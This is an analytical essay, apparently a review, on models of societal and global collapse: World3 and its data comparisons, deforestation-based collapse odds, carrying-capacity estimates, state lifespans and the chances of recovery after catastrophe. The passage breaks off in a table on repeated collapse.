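Downturns linked to climate had the lowest median score, 0.65, which corresponds to a fall of 21 percent, so many of the events were much smaller than a collapse. Eleven downturns in the Caribbean, Korea and central China ended with more activity than they started with, though less than steady growth would have produced.

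Riris and colleagues found that activity fell less and recovered more when downturns were more frequent. Frequency explained 46 percent of the variation in how much activity fell and 29 percent in how much it recovered. Farmers and herders had more frequent downturns than people who lived in other ways, such as by fishing or mixing wild and farmed food. The researchers suggest that repeated crises helped people learn about their land and strengthened ties between communities.

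The way Riris and colleagues measured frequency weakens this conclusion. They divided each downturn's place in its region's sequence by that downturn's length. A region's fourth downturn therefore counts as 100 per thousand years if it lasted 40 years, but as 10 if it lasted 400, regardless of how long ago the third one ended. Short downturns have less time to become deep, so "frequent" downturns could appear milder even if nobody had learned anything.

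The measure can also differ greatly from the actual frequency. One South African region had 17 downturns in 9,950 years, or 1.7 per thousand years. The paper gives the region's median frequency as a logarithm, 2.41, which is about 11 per thousand years if the logarithm is natural and 257 if it is base 10.

Later downturns are also milder in Brander and Taylor's model, although the simulated islanders never change their behaviour. The choice of cases adds another bias, because Riris and colleagues excluded studies that reported no downturns. A population that dies out in its first crisis also cannot have a second, so regions with many downturns must be places where people survived or returned.

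### The lifespan of states

The longest comparative records concern governments. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes an analysis by Scheffer and colleagues of 324 premodern states over five millennia. They used survival analysis, which estimates the risk of something ending at each age if it has lasted that long. A state's risk of ending rose steeply during its first two centuries and then levelled off.

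Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that a second database, with 291 polities, showed the same pattern. An earlier study of 42 empires had found no effect of age. If a state's risk of ending were a constant 0.5 percent a year, 61 percent of states would survive their first century, and the same share of those would survive the second. If the risk rose evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 percent a year over two centuries, 74 percent would survive the first century, but only half of those would survive the second.

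Gaps in the historical record could produce some of this rise, because states that lasted only a few decades are easier to miss. If states faced a constant 0.5 percent risk of ending each year, about 22 percent would end within fifty years. If historians had lost track of half of those, the apparent risk in that period would be only 0.27 percent a year. Missing states could therefore explain a low risk in the first few decades, but they are a less convincing explanation for a rise that continues for two centuries.

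The end of a state can also mean very different things. According to Resilience, the databases count events ranging from a new ruling elite to a full-scale collapse with population loss. A farmer might have noticed little difference under a new dynasty, and some people became better off when a predatory state fell. Dates can be disputed too. The end of the Byzantine Empire could be dated to 1204, when crusaders partitioned it, or to 1453, when Constantinople fell to the Turks.

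Environmental damage is one possible reason for the rising risk, along with inequality and conflict within the elite, but the analysis does not test these explanations against each other. In the simulations of *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, many states end because the elite has too many members for the available positions. The first states take about 500 years to reach that point. Their successors start with larger populations and take about 200 years, so a typical lifespan of two centuries can arise without damage to the land.

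## Models of the whole world and their record

Modellers of the whole world can't test a model on other worlds, so they can only check whether it has matched global data so far. World3 has the longest record. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for the Club of Rome, an international group worried about the consequences of economic growth, and Donella Meadows and colleagues published its results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Two recent approaches are much simpler. One applies Bologna and Flores's Easter Island equations to the world's forests, and the other estimates the Earth's carrying capacity from population figures alone.

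### How World3 produces a peak and a fall

World3 simulates the world's population, capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100, without dividing the world into countries. Brander and Taylor's model has two state variables, the quantities whose current values determine what happens next, while World3 has twelve, according to *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025).

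Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, trace the model's exponential growth to two feedback loops. A larger population has more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. More factories and machines produce more output, and people invest part of it in still more factories and machines. Limited farmland, shrinking resources and pollution counteract both loops, but only after a delay. Pollution may take decades to harm health or harvests, and by then people have emitted much more of it.

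For the "standard run", the modellers chose settings that roughly reproduced growth from 1900 to 1970 and then left them unchanged. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, explains why growth ends. While more than half of the non-renewable resources remain, extracting them takes only 5 percent of the world's capital. When 30 percent remain, it takes half. A simplified equation shows the effect:

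growth rate of capital = i(1 − f) − w

Here f is the share of capital that extraction takes, w is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, and i is the fraction that investment would add each year if extraction took none. With invented values of 12 percent for i and 7 percent for w, capital grows by 4.4 percent a year when f is 5 percent, stops growing when f reaches 42 percent, and shrinks by 1 percent a year when f is 50 percent. The feedback loop behind the earlier growth then drives the decline, because less capital produces less output to invest.

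In the standard run, industrial output per person starts to fall steeply around 2015. Farms receive fewer industrial inputs, health services decline, and the death rate rises from about 2020. The population peaks around 2030 and then falls by about half a billion a decade, or roughly 6 percent of a population of 8 billion. The economy therefore collapses much faster than the population.

Doubling the initial resources does not prevent a collapse in World3, because pollution causes one instead. Growth also uses up the extra resources quickly. If use rises by 3 percent a year, a stock that would last 100 years at today's rate lasts only 46, and a stock twice as large lasts 65.

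### Fifty years of comparisons

Turner (2008) compared the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted well, while scenarios with better technology or stabilising policies did not. The 2014 update extended most of the data to about 2010 and reached the same conclusion.

*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four scenarios from the modellers' revised 2004 version with data on ten variables. A scenario counted as a closest fit for a variable if it matched the data best and its errors in both level and recent change stayed within set limits. Tied scenarios all counted. The last four columns below show how far each scenario was above or below the observed level.

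| Scenario | Outcome | Closest fits | Population | Food per person | Human welfare | Ecological footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 | −6% | −15% | −4% | +15% |
| Doubled resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 | −5% | −14% | −2% | +19% |
| Doubled resources and very fast technological progress | Decline from rising costs, without collapse | 7 | −5% | −12% | −1% | +18% |
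| The same, with small families and limits on industry from 2002 | Population and welfare stabilise | 3 | −11% | −10% | −1% | +13% |

Herrington concludes that the data agree best with the two middle scenarios, and that growth will probably stop within a decade or so. But the last scenario, which assumes that the world restrained its industry from 2002, comes closest to the observed levels of food and footprint and ties for closest on welfare, even though that restraint did not happen. It scores worst partly because its recent rates of change don't match the observed ones well, and a few more years of data could alter that result.

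Nebel and colleagues fitted the model to the data by having a computer vary 35 settings to reduce the error over the previous 50 years. In the resulting scenario, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030. The overall error is 18 percent lower than in the standard run, but the fit is worse for food, non-renewable resources and human welfare. Food and resources are central to the predicted collapse, so the improvement elsewhere adds little support for it.

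Some of the new settings are also hard to believe. The share of people in the labour force rises from 75 to 102 percent. The delay before pollution takes effect grows from 20 to 116 years, which helps explain why pollution peaks about half a century later. Nebel and colleagues also found that the standard run fits slightly better than the version with doubled resources, the reverse of Herrington's ranking, although both studies used the revised model. The ranking therefore depends on how researchers measure the fit.

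A newer comparison, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, added motor vehicle production to Nebel and colleagues' graph. Nebel and colleagues' curve implied a significant economic slump by 2025, but recent vehicle production did not follow it. Vehicles are only one industry, but this comparison tests the predicted fall rather than the rise before it.

### Why a good match says little about the turning point

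A match with the data supports one scenario over another only if the two predicted different data. Herrington notes that several scenarios hardly differ before 2020, and the standard run and the doubled-resources run have exactly the same curve for non-renewable resources when each is measured as a fraction of its starting stock. Twenty years of agreement with the data therefore barely changes the odds of collapse relative to a mild decline. The same problem arose with the simplest equations, where a population heading for a crash and one heading for a stable ceiling were almost the same size after a century.

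The size of the world's original resource stock determines when the standard run turns from growth to decline, but it is also among the least certain quantities. Turner used two estimates of original energy resources, 60,000 and 150,000 exajoules. The data follow the standard run under the lower estimate and the advanced-technology scenario under the higher one. *Understanding Global Systems Today*, a calibration of the model to data from 1995 to 2012, did not assess overshoot, because accurate data on physical limits do not exist.

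Nebel and colleagues accept that the relationships in their World3 model hold only for "the rising edge", the period of growth before collapse. The model keeps the links between its variables fixed, but people would reorganise the economy during a collapse. This limits the model's use for predicting how far the world would fall. The same reasoning applies to the turn from growth to decline, since people may reorganise as soon as resources become expensive.

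The first downturn predicted by the 1972 standard run, a steep fall in industrial output per person from about 2015, did not appear on time. In 2023, Nebel and colleagues found slower growth in industrial production but no turning point yet. They suggest that recent drops in human development and education, and a higher death rate in 2020, may be signs of limits to growth, but the Covid-19 pandemic is a simpler explanation for changes in those years.

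None of this shows that growth can continue forever. ICREA's 2025 review, *50 years after the Limits to Growth report*, finds increasing evidence that continuous growth is incompatible with the planet's wellbeing. That could be true even if World3 is wrong about the date, cause and steepness of the decline.

### Prices, substitutes and the choice of settings

World3 contains no prices. The economists Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow objected in the early 1970s that a scarce resource becomes more expensive, which encourages people to use less of it and find substitutes. Solow also expected governments to respond to pollution with regulation and taxes.

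Turner replies that the model does not need explicit prices, because the modellers calibrated it to how the economy responds to abundance and scarcity. This answer is incomplete, because the calibration period, 1900 to 1970, had little of the global scarcity that the standard run predicts and so could not show how strongly people would respond to it. Herrington's reply on pollution is better. Prices can discourage damage only if they include its cost, and governments still subsidise fossil fuels. These subsidies amount to an estimated 6.4 percent of world output if untaxed damage is counted as a subsidy.

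Other critics thought the modellers underestimated invention. The modellers answered that they had tested technological progress well above historical rates, and that it did not prevent a decline unless people also changed their values and policies. But the advanced-technology scenario ends in a moderate decline because the technology becomes expensive. The modellers had to make an assumption about whether clean energy or recycling becomes cheaper or more expensive as people use more of it, which is an empirical question.

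The critics Vermeulen and de Jongh showed in 1976 that changing three industrial settings by 10 percent from 1970 onwards greatly altered the results. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) concludes that the modellers had to tune sensitive settings to get their published results. Turner repeated the 10 percent test and found that the changes only delayed the collapse. Output per person stayed level for decades, then fell. This is a good defence of the general pattern, but a delay of decades matters a lot to anyone using the model to predict when a crisis will come.

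Defenders also point out, as Badoual and colleagues report, that most runs end in collapse even when the assumptions vary. But those runs all use the same equations, so their agreement cannot show that the equations are right. Some popular criticism was false. Later writers often claimed that the 1972 book had predicted collapse or resource exhaustion before 2000, but every turning point in its graphs comes after that year.

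### A 90 percent chance of collapse from Easter Island's equations

In *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, Bologna and Aquino (2020) used Bologna and Flores's equations with the world's forests as the resource. Their most optimistic estimate of the chance that civilisation avoids a catastrophic collapse was below 10 percent.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Maximum forest (K) | 60 million km² |
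| Forest today | 40 million km² |
| Population growth rate (r) | 1% a year |
| Forest regrowth rate (g) | 0.001 a year |
| Harvest rate per person (a) | 10⁻¹² a year |
| Support ratio (c) | 170 or 700 people per km² of forest |

The 10 percent depends on both these equations and a model of technology, which Bologna and Aquino measure by energy use. Technology grows at a fixed rate, with random pauses. A run succeeds only if humanity captures the Sun's entire output, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, before the population peaks. That is 40 trillion times their figure of 10¹³ watts for current energy use.

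Under this rule, a world with modest energy needs and protected forests fails, as does one whose population peaks because people choose to have fewer children. Bologna and Aquino don't explain how so much energy would replace forests, or why a much smaller amount would be useless. On the other hand, they assume that technology grows implausibly fast. They apply Moore's law, the doubling of computer-chip complexity every two years, to energy. At a steady growth rate of 2 percent a year, reaching the target would take almost 1,600 years.

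The probability is also extremely sensitive to timing, and the published percentage mostly reflects whether the population peaks before or after the narrow range of years in which runs reach the energy target. If growth never paused, energy use would reach the target in 91 years. The simulations alternate growth and stagnation in periods averaging about one and four years, figures taken from US business cycles. If growth lasts four years and stagnation one, as in those cycles, reaching the target takes about 113 years on average, and nearly all runs finish within 13 years of that. With c at 700 and 6 billion people at the start, the population in the paper peaks after 130 years, so almost every run should succeed. In a numerical solution of the equations, starting with 7.5 billion people and the same forest brings the peak forward to about 97 years, and almost every run then fails.

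### What happens after the peak

Bologna and Aquino call the population peak the "no-return point" and say that a rapid, disastrous collapse follows. Their own values give something slower. The equilibrium population is

N* = cK/(1 + acK/g).

With c at 170, cK is 10.2 billion people and acK/g is 10.2, so the population settles at 10.2/11.2 = 0.91 billion. With c at 700, cK is 42 billion and acK/g is 42, so it settles at 42/43 = 0.98 billion. The results are close because both are just below g/a, which is one billion.

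Losing about nine-tenths of humanity would be an enormous catastrophe, but not extinction. The decline is also gradual. With c at 700, the population peaks at about 10.5 billion, never shrinks by more than about 0.6 percent a year, and takes around 150 years to halve. With c at 170, it shrinks even more slowly. Bologna and Aquino argue that a real decline would be chaotic rather than orderly. That is plausible, but it means they assume the rapid collapse rather than derive it from their equations.

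The value of c that they consider more realistic, 170, contradicts the population figures in the same paper. It implies that today's 40 million square kilometres of forest can support 6.8 billion people, but the paper puts the current population at 7.5 billion. With that value, the equations predict that the population should already be shrinking, but it has reached about 8.3 billion, according to Cockerill (2026), in *Earth's Population Has Surpassed The Planet's Capacity, Study Suggests*.

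The assumed forest loss is also too high. Bologna and Aquino used satellite figures for 2000 to 2012 that amount to about 190,000 square kilometres of deforestation a year. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025* puts deforestation at about 109,000 square kilometres a year for 2015 to 2025, and net loss, which counts new forest, at about 41,000. With 7.5 billion people, the model's forest shrinks by about 290,000 square kilometres a year, seven times the net loss.

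If *a* is fitted to the net forest loss and the model's regrowth rate is kept, *a* falls to about a sixth of its published value. The equilibrium then rises to about 3.8 billion people with *c* at 170, or 5.2 billion with *c* at 700. These figures still assume, as the Easter Island models do, that losing forest always lowers carrying capacity, even though farmers clear forest to grow food.

A year later, the same researchers dropped the assumption of constant population growth and let the growth rate r fall over time (Aquino and Bologna, 2021, *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability*). With c at 700, the chance of success rose from 10–20 percent to more than 90 percent, as one would expect if the outcome depends on a narrow window. With c below 600, it stayed very low. The abstract says that r falls by 1.7 percent a year, but the text says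 0.017 percent. The result probably depends on the larger figure, because the smaller one would lower r by only about 2 percent in 130 years, too little to matter much.

### Estimating the Earth's carrying capacity from population growth

A review of 94 estimates of the Earth's human carrying capacity, taken from 51 studies, found a range from 650 million to 288 billion people, with a combined estimate of 7.7 billion. The answer depends on technology, how much each person consumes and which resource runs short first.

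Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, tried to avoid those choices by using population figures alone. For each year since 1800, they calculated the growth rate r and plotted it against the population N. Until 1949, growth tended to speed up as the population rose, which they attribute to technology, fossil fuels and better living conditions. After an irregular period in the 1950s, the pattern reversed. From 1962 growth slowed almost in a straight line:

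r ≈ 0.0285 − 0.0024N, with N in billions.

Growth reaches zero when N is 0.0285/0.0024, or about 11.9 billion. They give a range of 11.7 to 12.4 billion and expect the world to reach it between 2067 and 2076. But under this equation, growth slows as the population nears the limit, and the population never quite reaches it. Starting from 8.1 billion in 2023, it would be about 10.6 billion in 2070 and would come within 1 percent of the limit only around 2160.

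The researchers do not consider 12 billion sustainable, because people would reach it by using up stocks such as fossil fuels. They put the sustainable population at about 2.5 billion, based on the fastest growth rate before 1950, which occurred in 1929–30, although the world then had only about 2 billion people. It is unclear why the population size at which growth was fastest should be the size the Earth can support indefinitely. Growth was faster in 1962–63, when there were about 3.2 billion people, but the method excludes those years.

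A second calculation seems to confirm the figure. People now use resources as if they had 1.7 Earths, according to the ecological footprint, which compares consumption with what land and sea can regenerate. If 8 billion people use 1.7 Earths and the target is half an Earth, the sustainable population is

8 × 0.5/1.7 ≈ 2.35 billion.

The agreement depends on the target, because using one whole Earth would allow 4.7 billion people at today's average consumption. That is still far below the present population, so humanity is in overshoot if one accepts the footprint measure, but the agreement does not independently support the figure of 2.5 billion.

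The ecologist Phillip Haubrock published a critique with seven objections, which Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) answered in *Reply to comment on 'Global human population has surpassed Earth's sustainable carrying capacity'*. Haubrock mainly argued that growth slowed because of the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones, and not because resources were running short. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues deny inferring from slower growth alone that the population had exceeded a limit. They argue that a larger population can slow its own growth without famine, through institutions, the cost of raising children, the risk of conflict and people's health.

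That is possible, but the data cannot show it. Since 1962 the population has risen by roughly 80 million every year, so plotting growth against population is almost the same as plotting it against time. Schooling and contraception also spread over those decades, and either would produce a similar line. The paper reports that fertility fell while life expectancy rose, the opposite of what we would expect if people were dying from shortages. Growth could fall towards zero in a straight line because people are approaching a physical limit, which is the usual meaning of carrying capacity, or because they are deciding to have fewer children.

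Haubrock also objected to correlating population with temperature and emissions, since quantities that rise together can appear connected when they are not. The researchers agreed that their correlations do not prove causation. They also accepted that any "sustainable" population depends on judgements about acceptable consumption and environmental damage, although they had presented their estimate of 2.5 billion as free of the unjustified assumptions behind earlier ones.

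### When more food no longer means more births

In Brander and Taylor's model, a larger harvest per person always makes the population grow faster. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) explains that Malthus generalised from an unusual period. Death rates fall early in the demographic transition, while families are still large, so the population grows rapidly. Later, birth rates fall too and growth slows or stops.

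Income is only part of the reason. The reply by Bradshaw and colleagues cites the Indian state of Kerala, where women averaged 1.8 children in 1991 despite modest incomes. That is below the level of about 2.1 that keeps a population steady where few children die. Researchers attribute Kerala's low fertility to widespread education, public health services and greater power for women. In the much richer United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, women averaged about 4.3 and 5.8 children between 1980 and 2000.

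This changes the model's behaviour as well as its numbers. If population growth is negative when people are starving, positive at moderate incomes and negative again when they are well off, it is zero at two levels of harvest per person. The lower one is stable, like Brander and Taylor's equilibrium. The higher one is unstable. A small fall in population leaves more for each person, which lowers births and makes the population fall further, while a small rise pushes the society towards the poorer equilibrium.

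A shrinking population is therefore no longer evidence of shortage. In its 2024 projections, the UN expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly, mainly because of low fertility. Bologna and Aquino's run with c at 700 has a similar peak, 10.5 billion, but there growth ends because forests can no longer support everyone. Even if the growth rate r is allowed to fall, it stays positive, so the population in their equations can still shrink only when it exceeds its carrying capacity.

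Projections of low fertility could be wrong, especially for sub-Saharan Africa, where Bradshaw and colleagues found that growth began to slow only around 2010. Their estimates for that region run from 3.2 to 5.2 billion people, the widest range of any region.

Fewer births also do not guarantee less pressure on resources. Erraticus' *Earth's Carrying Capacity for Human Life Is More Than You Think* (2018) notes that most warnings of ecological collapse now focus on consumption instead of population, and argues that growth in market economies becomes slower and less resource-intensive as they get richer. Total resource use can still rise as growth changes in this way, even if the population stops growing.

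## From collapse to long-run risk: extinction, recovery and repeated collapse

A worldwide collapse would be a permanent loss only if everyone died, the survivors never rebuilt an industrial civilisation, or they built one that was worse or just as fragile. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of 99 percent of people, because all future generations would be lost too. Anyone who accepts this has a strong reason to ask whether humanity would recover, as 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out.

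The risk of permanent loss from overuse is the chance that depletion causes a global collapse, multiplied by the chance that one of these outcomes follows. The resource models are much more informative about the first probability than the second.

| Link in the chain | What the resource models contain |
|---|---|
| Depletion | The core of every model |
| Collapse | Loss of population in nearly all of them, loss of complexity in a few |
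| Extinction | The fate of one closed population, often with a minimum size taken from elsewhere |
| Failure to recover | No industry to rebuild, except in World3, which stops in 2100 |
| Recovery into an equally fragile society | Repeated booms and crashes, as in some HANDY runs |
| Recovery into a worse society | Nothing about freedom, violence or values |

Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the risk from climate change at only about one in a thousand, and the risk from all other environmental damage at about the same. He is fairly optimistic about recovery, partly because the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans without ending European civilisation.

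### Whether scattered survivors would die out

The most detailed estimates come from Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether humanity would die out within a few decades of a global collapse. She defines collapse as a loss of complexity in which nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and government systems fail at once for more than six months. She combines this loss with different death tolls.

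| Share of people killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, plus biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None assumed | Passes 50% somewhere in this range |

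In the mildest case, she expects existing food stocks to feed billions of people for only several months to a year. Many would then starve or die fighting over supplies, and a smaller number could live on what was left for up to a decade while they learned to farm. One to two billion people already farm to feed themselves. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest kept their land and seed, at least 50 million could still farm.

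Joseph Henrich, who modelled the loss of skills in Tasmania, has collected counterexamples. In places where local people lived comfortably, fit, well-equipped European explorers starved because they didn't know how to find or prepare the food. Rodriguez found that a popular survival handbook contains almost all the information these explorers lacked. Such a handbook would help survivors, although using a technique while hungry is much harder than reading about it.

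Her main argument is that many independent groups are unlikely to all die out, even if each one probably would. If each of n groups has a chance p of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all of them die out is pⁿ. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is then 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it rises to 45 percent, but a 99 percent chance of dying out is less plausible for groups that large.

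Rodriguez acknowledges that shared dangers would make extinction more likely than this. Uncertainty about p also makes it more likely, even if no disaster strikes more than one group. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that p is 99 percent and a 10 percent chance that life after the collapse is much harder than expected, so that p is 99.99 percent. In that harder case, the chance that all 800 groups die out is 92 percent. The overall chance of extinction is then about 9 percent, nearly 300 times the original figure. The calculation therefore justifies great confidence in humanity's survival only if one is also confident about how hard survival would be.

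Distance is a smaller obstacle. If 800,000 survivors lived in groups of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each group would have about 1,900 square kilometres, somewhat less than the English county of Oxfordshire. Groups that wanted to meet could probably do so within a generation and form a population larger than the few hundred people they might need. Survivors crowded into one refuge would be in more danger. In Rodriguez's example, a nuclear winter leaves only part of Australia habitable, and one more war or drought there could affect everybody.

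Resource depletion alone would have to be far deadlier than in the world models to bring the population this low. Even in the equations behind Bologna and Aquino's below-10-percent estimate, about 900 million people remain, more than ten thousand times the 80,000 at the top of Rodriguez's turning-point range. A shortage would be more likely to contribute to extinction by provoking a nuclear or biological war.

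### Dependence on one world economy

Luke Kemp, who researches collapse, is more worried. *Goliath's Curse* (2025) describes large states as hierarchies that depend on extracting wealth from their subjects. He argues that they arose where rulers could seize stored crops, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving, and that inequality then weakened them from within. He also argues that many ordinary people lived better after these states fell. Kemp had earlier developed the link between extraction and fragility in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, which also includes Haydn Belfield's chapter on collapse, recovery and existential risk.

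Kemp expects a modern collapse to be more harmful than earlier ones. Earlier peoples could return to farming or foraging when a state failed, but most people in rich countries have never grown their own food. States now have nuclear weapons, and their economies are so closely connected that they could fail together.

His claim about the past needs qualifying, because evidence that survivors ate better doesn't show how many people died. In Brander and Taylor's model, each person's harvest rises once the population has fallen far enough for the forest to recover. The Black Death left some survivors with up to twice the resources they had before. Signs of better nutrition in skeletons after a collapse could therefore reflect freedom from a predatory state, a high death toll or both.

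The argument that modern economies are fragile rests on how many inputs production now requires. Suppose a factory needs 100 different inputs, and in a crisis each has a 99 percent chance of arriving. The factory has everything it needs only 37 percent of the time. With two independent suppliers for each input, that rises to 99 percent. But if all the suppliers depend on a power grid with a 20 percent chance of failing, it drops to 79 percent, and adding more suppliers barely helps. Trade therefore protects against local failures but not against the failure of systems everyone shares. In the linked-island models, a restrained neighbour could save an overusing society, but there is no outside society that could save the world economy.

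A rich economy also has reserves that a subsistence economy lacks. People can eat grain meant for livestock, give up luxuries, move workers into farming and use cruder products when components run out. It is uncertain how much this would help. Rodriguez reports that Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, and several Princeton researchers think civilisation could well collapse if half the population died, or even less than half. One expert told her that some specialists put the danger point for the economy at 40 percent of people dead or not working, but she found no written source for the figure. Most of the experts she consulted thought it exceedingly unlikely that critical systems would fail everywhere if half the population died but infrastructure was intact.

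The Black Death shows that a society can survive enormous losses, but it is only limited reassurance because most medieval Europeans were farmers who could keep feeding themselves when distant trade failed.

### A second industrial revolution

If survivors fell back to hunting and gathering, they would have to reinvent farming and then industry. Farming began independently in several regions after the last Ice Age, so it would probably return wherever the climate allowed. Industrialisation happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and then spread so quickly that no other region had time to industrialise independently. Some historians think China came close under the Song dynasty, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery. Others believe Britain's combination of coal, high wages, colonies and scientific culture was unusual.

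In a draft on recovery from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez's best guess was that a farming society would typically need 10,000 years to industrialise. A single case is weak evidence for an average. If the chance of industrialising were the same every year, one society that took about 10,000 years would be compatible with an average anywhere from 3,300 to 195,000 years, at 90 percent confidence.

She then assumed that leftover tools and knowledge would speed up recovery between 3 and 90 times. That gives 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on more pessimistic assumptions. From the long survival of the human genus, she put the risk of natural extinction at one in 870,000 a year. The chance of lasting t years is then

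e^(−t/870,000),

which is 99.99 percent for 100 years and 96 percent for 33,000. Rodriguez rounds the range to 97 to 99.99 percent and calls it the odds of recovering technological civilisation.

The formula gives only the chance that no natural disaster kills everyone before industry returns, and it assumes that industry would eventually return. Someone who thinks a lack of coal would prevent a second industrial revolution could accept every number and still expect no recovery. Rodriguez published the draft more than two years later with a warning that parts were probably wrong. She had become more worried about stagnation, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

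People have already burned much of the coal that was easy to reach, which could make recovery from a collapse harder. What remains is often deep underground, and mining it takes pumps and machines that themselves need fuel. In his 2015 essay *Out of the Ashes*, Dartnell concluded that industrialising without coal would be very difficult at the least, though perhaps not impossible. The philosopher William MacAskill recommends leaving some accessible coal in the ground as insurance.

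Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, but it needs a lot of land. Assume that a tonne of iron takes 0.7 tonnes of charcoal, that four tonnes of wood make one tonne of charcoal, and that a hectare of managed woodland yields five tonnes of dry wood a year. Each tonne of yearly iron output then requires

0.7 × 4 / 5 = 0.56 hectares.

Making a million tonnes of iron a year with charcoal would take 5,600 square kilometres of woodland, which a medium-sized country could spare. The world now produces more than a thousand times as much iron from ore, and matching that would take at least a seventh of the world's forests. Charcoal could therefore support a modest iron industry but not a rapid return to present output.

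Survivors would need less new iron than the first industrialists did, because so much refined metal is already above ground. Roughly four tonnes of steel are in use per person today. If 99 percent of people died and the steel remained, each survivor would have about 400 tonnes. Melting it takes heat but not the carbon needed to turn ore into iron, so hydroelectricity would be enough. A plant with a steady output of one megawatt could melt nearly 9,000 tonnes a year in a crude furnace that used 1,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne. The hard part would be keeping or relearning the skills to build the furnace and generator.

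*What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video script summarising a chapter by MacAskill, adds that 80 million survivors would probably include engineers, chemists and farmers. They could take surviving machines apart to learn how they worked. But they would probably need fossil fuels at first, according to the script, since modern renewable energy equipment is difficult to make.

Soils are harder to replace than metal. Wood ash supplies potassium and manure supplies nitrogen, but much of the phosphorus that farmers spread washes away. Small farms can replace it with crushed bones. Larger ones would need mined phosphate, which Rodriguez considers plentiful enough for the next several centuries. With good crop rotation and simple machinery, she thinks one farm worker could support five other people, freeing many for mining, teaching and manufacturing. Severe erosion or a hotter climate would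 lower that number. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* cites an assessment in which six of sixteen large climate tipping elements were highly likely to be triggered at 1.5 to 2°C of warming.

On this evidence, depleted resources would probably make a second industrial revolution slower and smaller, but would not rule it out. Much would depend on how soon it began. Within a century of the collapse, survivors could still use many old machines and books. After several thousand years, most exposed steel would have rusted away, and the depletion of coal would matter more.

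### Civilisations on other planets

The astrophysicist Adam Frank and colleagues asked in 2018 whether any civilisation that uses a lot of energy is likely to damage its own planet. According to the University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse*, their model tracks a population and the state of its planet, measured by something like average temperature. Energy use helps the population grow but also changes the planet so that it supports fewer people. In some runs, the population switches to a less harmful resource.

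The university describes four outcomes. The population may level off safely, or it may shrink to a fraction of its peak and then hold steady. It may also collapse without switching resources, or switch too late and collapse anyway. The late switch resembles the failed rescues in Taylor's model and in Badoual and colleagues' extension of HANDY.

One of the four types of outcome could be far more common than the other three together, so Euronews's (2018) report that three of the four paths "ended in apocalypse" does not give the probability of collapse. Frank told Scientific American that the team was not predicting the history of any particular planet. The models also drew on the old account of Easter Island's collapse, which is no longer good evidence for them, though the equations don't depend on it.

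Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene*, replaced the general planetary state with a climate model. Let u be the rise in carbon dioxide in parts per million, and x the warming divided by the amount a civilisation can tolerate, which they set at 5°C for Earth. With their Earth values, the population changes at the rate

dN/dt = min[r(1 + u/30)N, r(C − N)] − rx²N.

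The first expression in the brackets makes growth speed up as people burn more fuel. The second prevents the population from exceeding a carrying capacity C, and the smaller of the two applies. The last term is the loss from warming. Once the limit on space applies, the population heads towards

C/(1 + x²).

That is half of C at 5°C of warming and a fifth at 10°C. In the model, carbon dioxide never leaves the air and people never stop emitting it, so warming continues as long as anyone is alive, and the population can't hold steady at any level above zero.

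Savitch and colleagues deliberately left out any response to climate change because they only wanted to know how often it would cut growth short. In their model, it did so for a wide range of orbits and starting atmospheres. They matched the model to Earth's population and temperature since 1820, but that was a period of growth, so it can't test the predicted decline. Their result suggests that fuel-burning civilisations would often run into climate trouble, but it doesn't show how many would survive it.

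### When collapse repeats

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) also models what happens after a collapse. It simulates ten possible futures for civilisation over 1,000 years, running each 200 times. The duty cycle, or share of time that a civilisation was technologically active, ranged from 38 to 100 percent. Seven futures collapsed in every run and two never did (Vartan, 2026, *A 1,000-Year Simulation Reveals What Could Save Civilization From Collapse*).

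Each civilisation starts with S units of resources and uses u units a year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, then restarts after a dormant period with a fraction q of the original stock. Without disasters, the first active period lasts S/u years and each later one lasts qS/u. Three of the futures that collapse have no random disasters, so their averages are easy to check.

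| Future | First active period | Dormant period | Later active periods | Published duty cycle | Share of time active after the first collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land, a low-impact society with scarce resources | 240 years | 100 years | 24 years | 38% | 19% |
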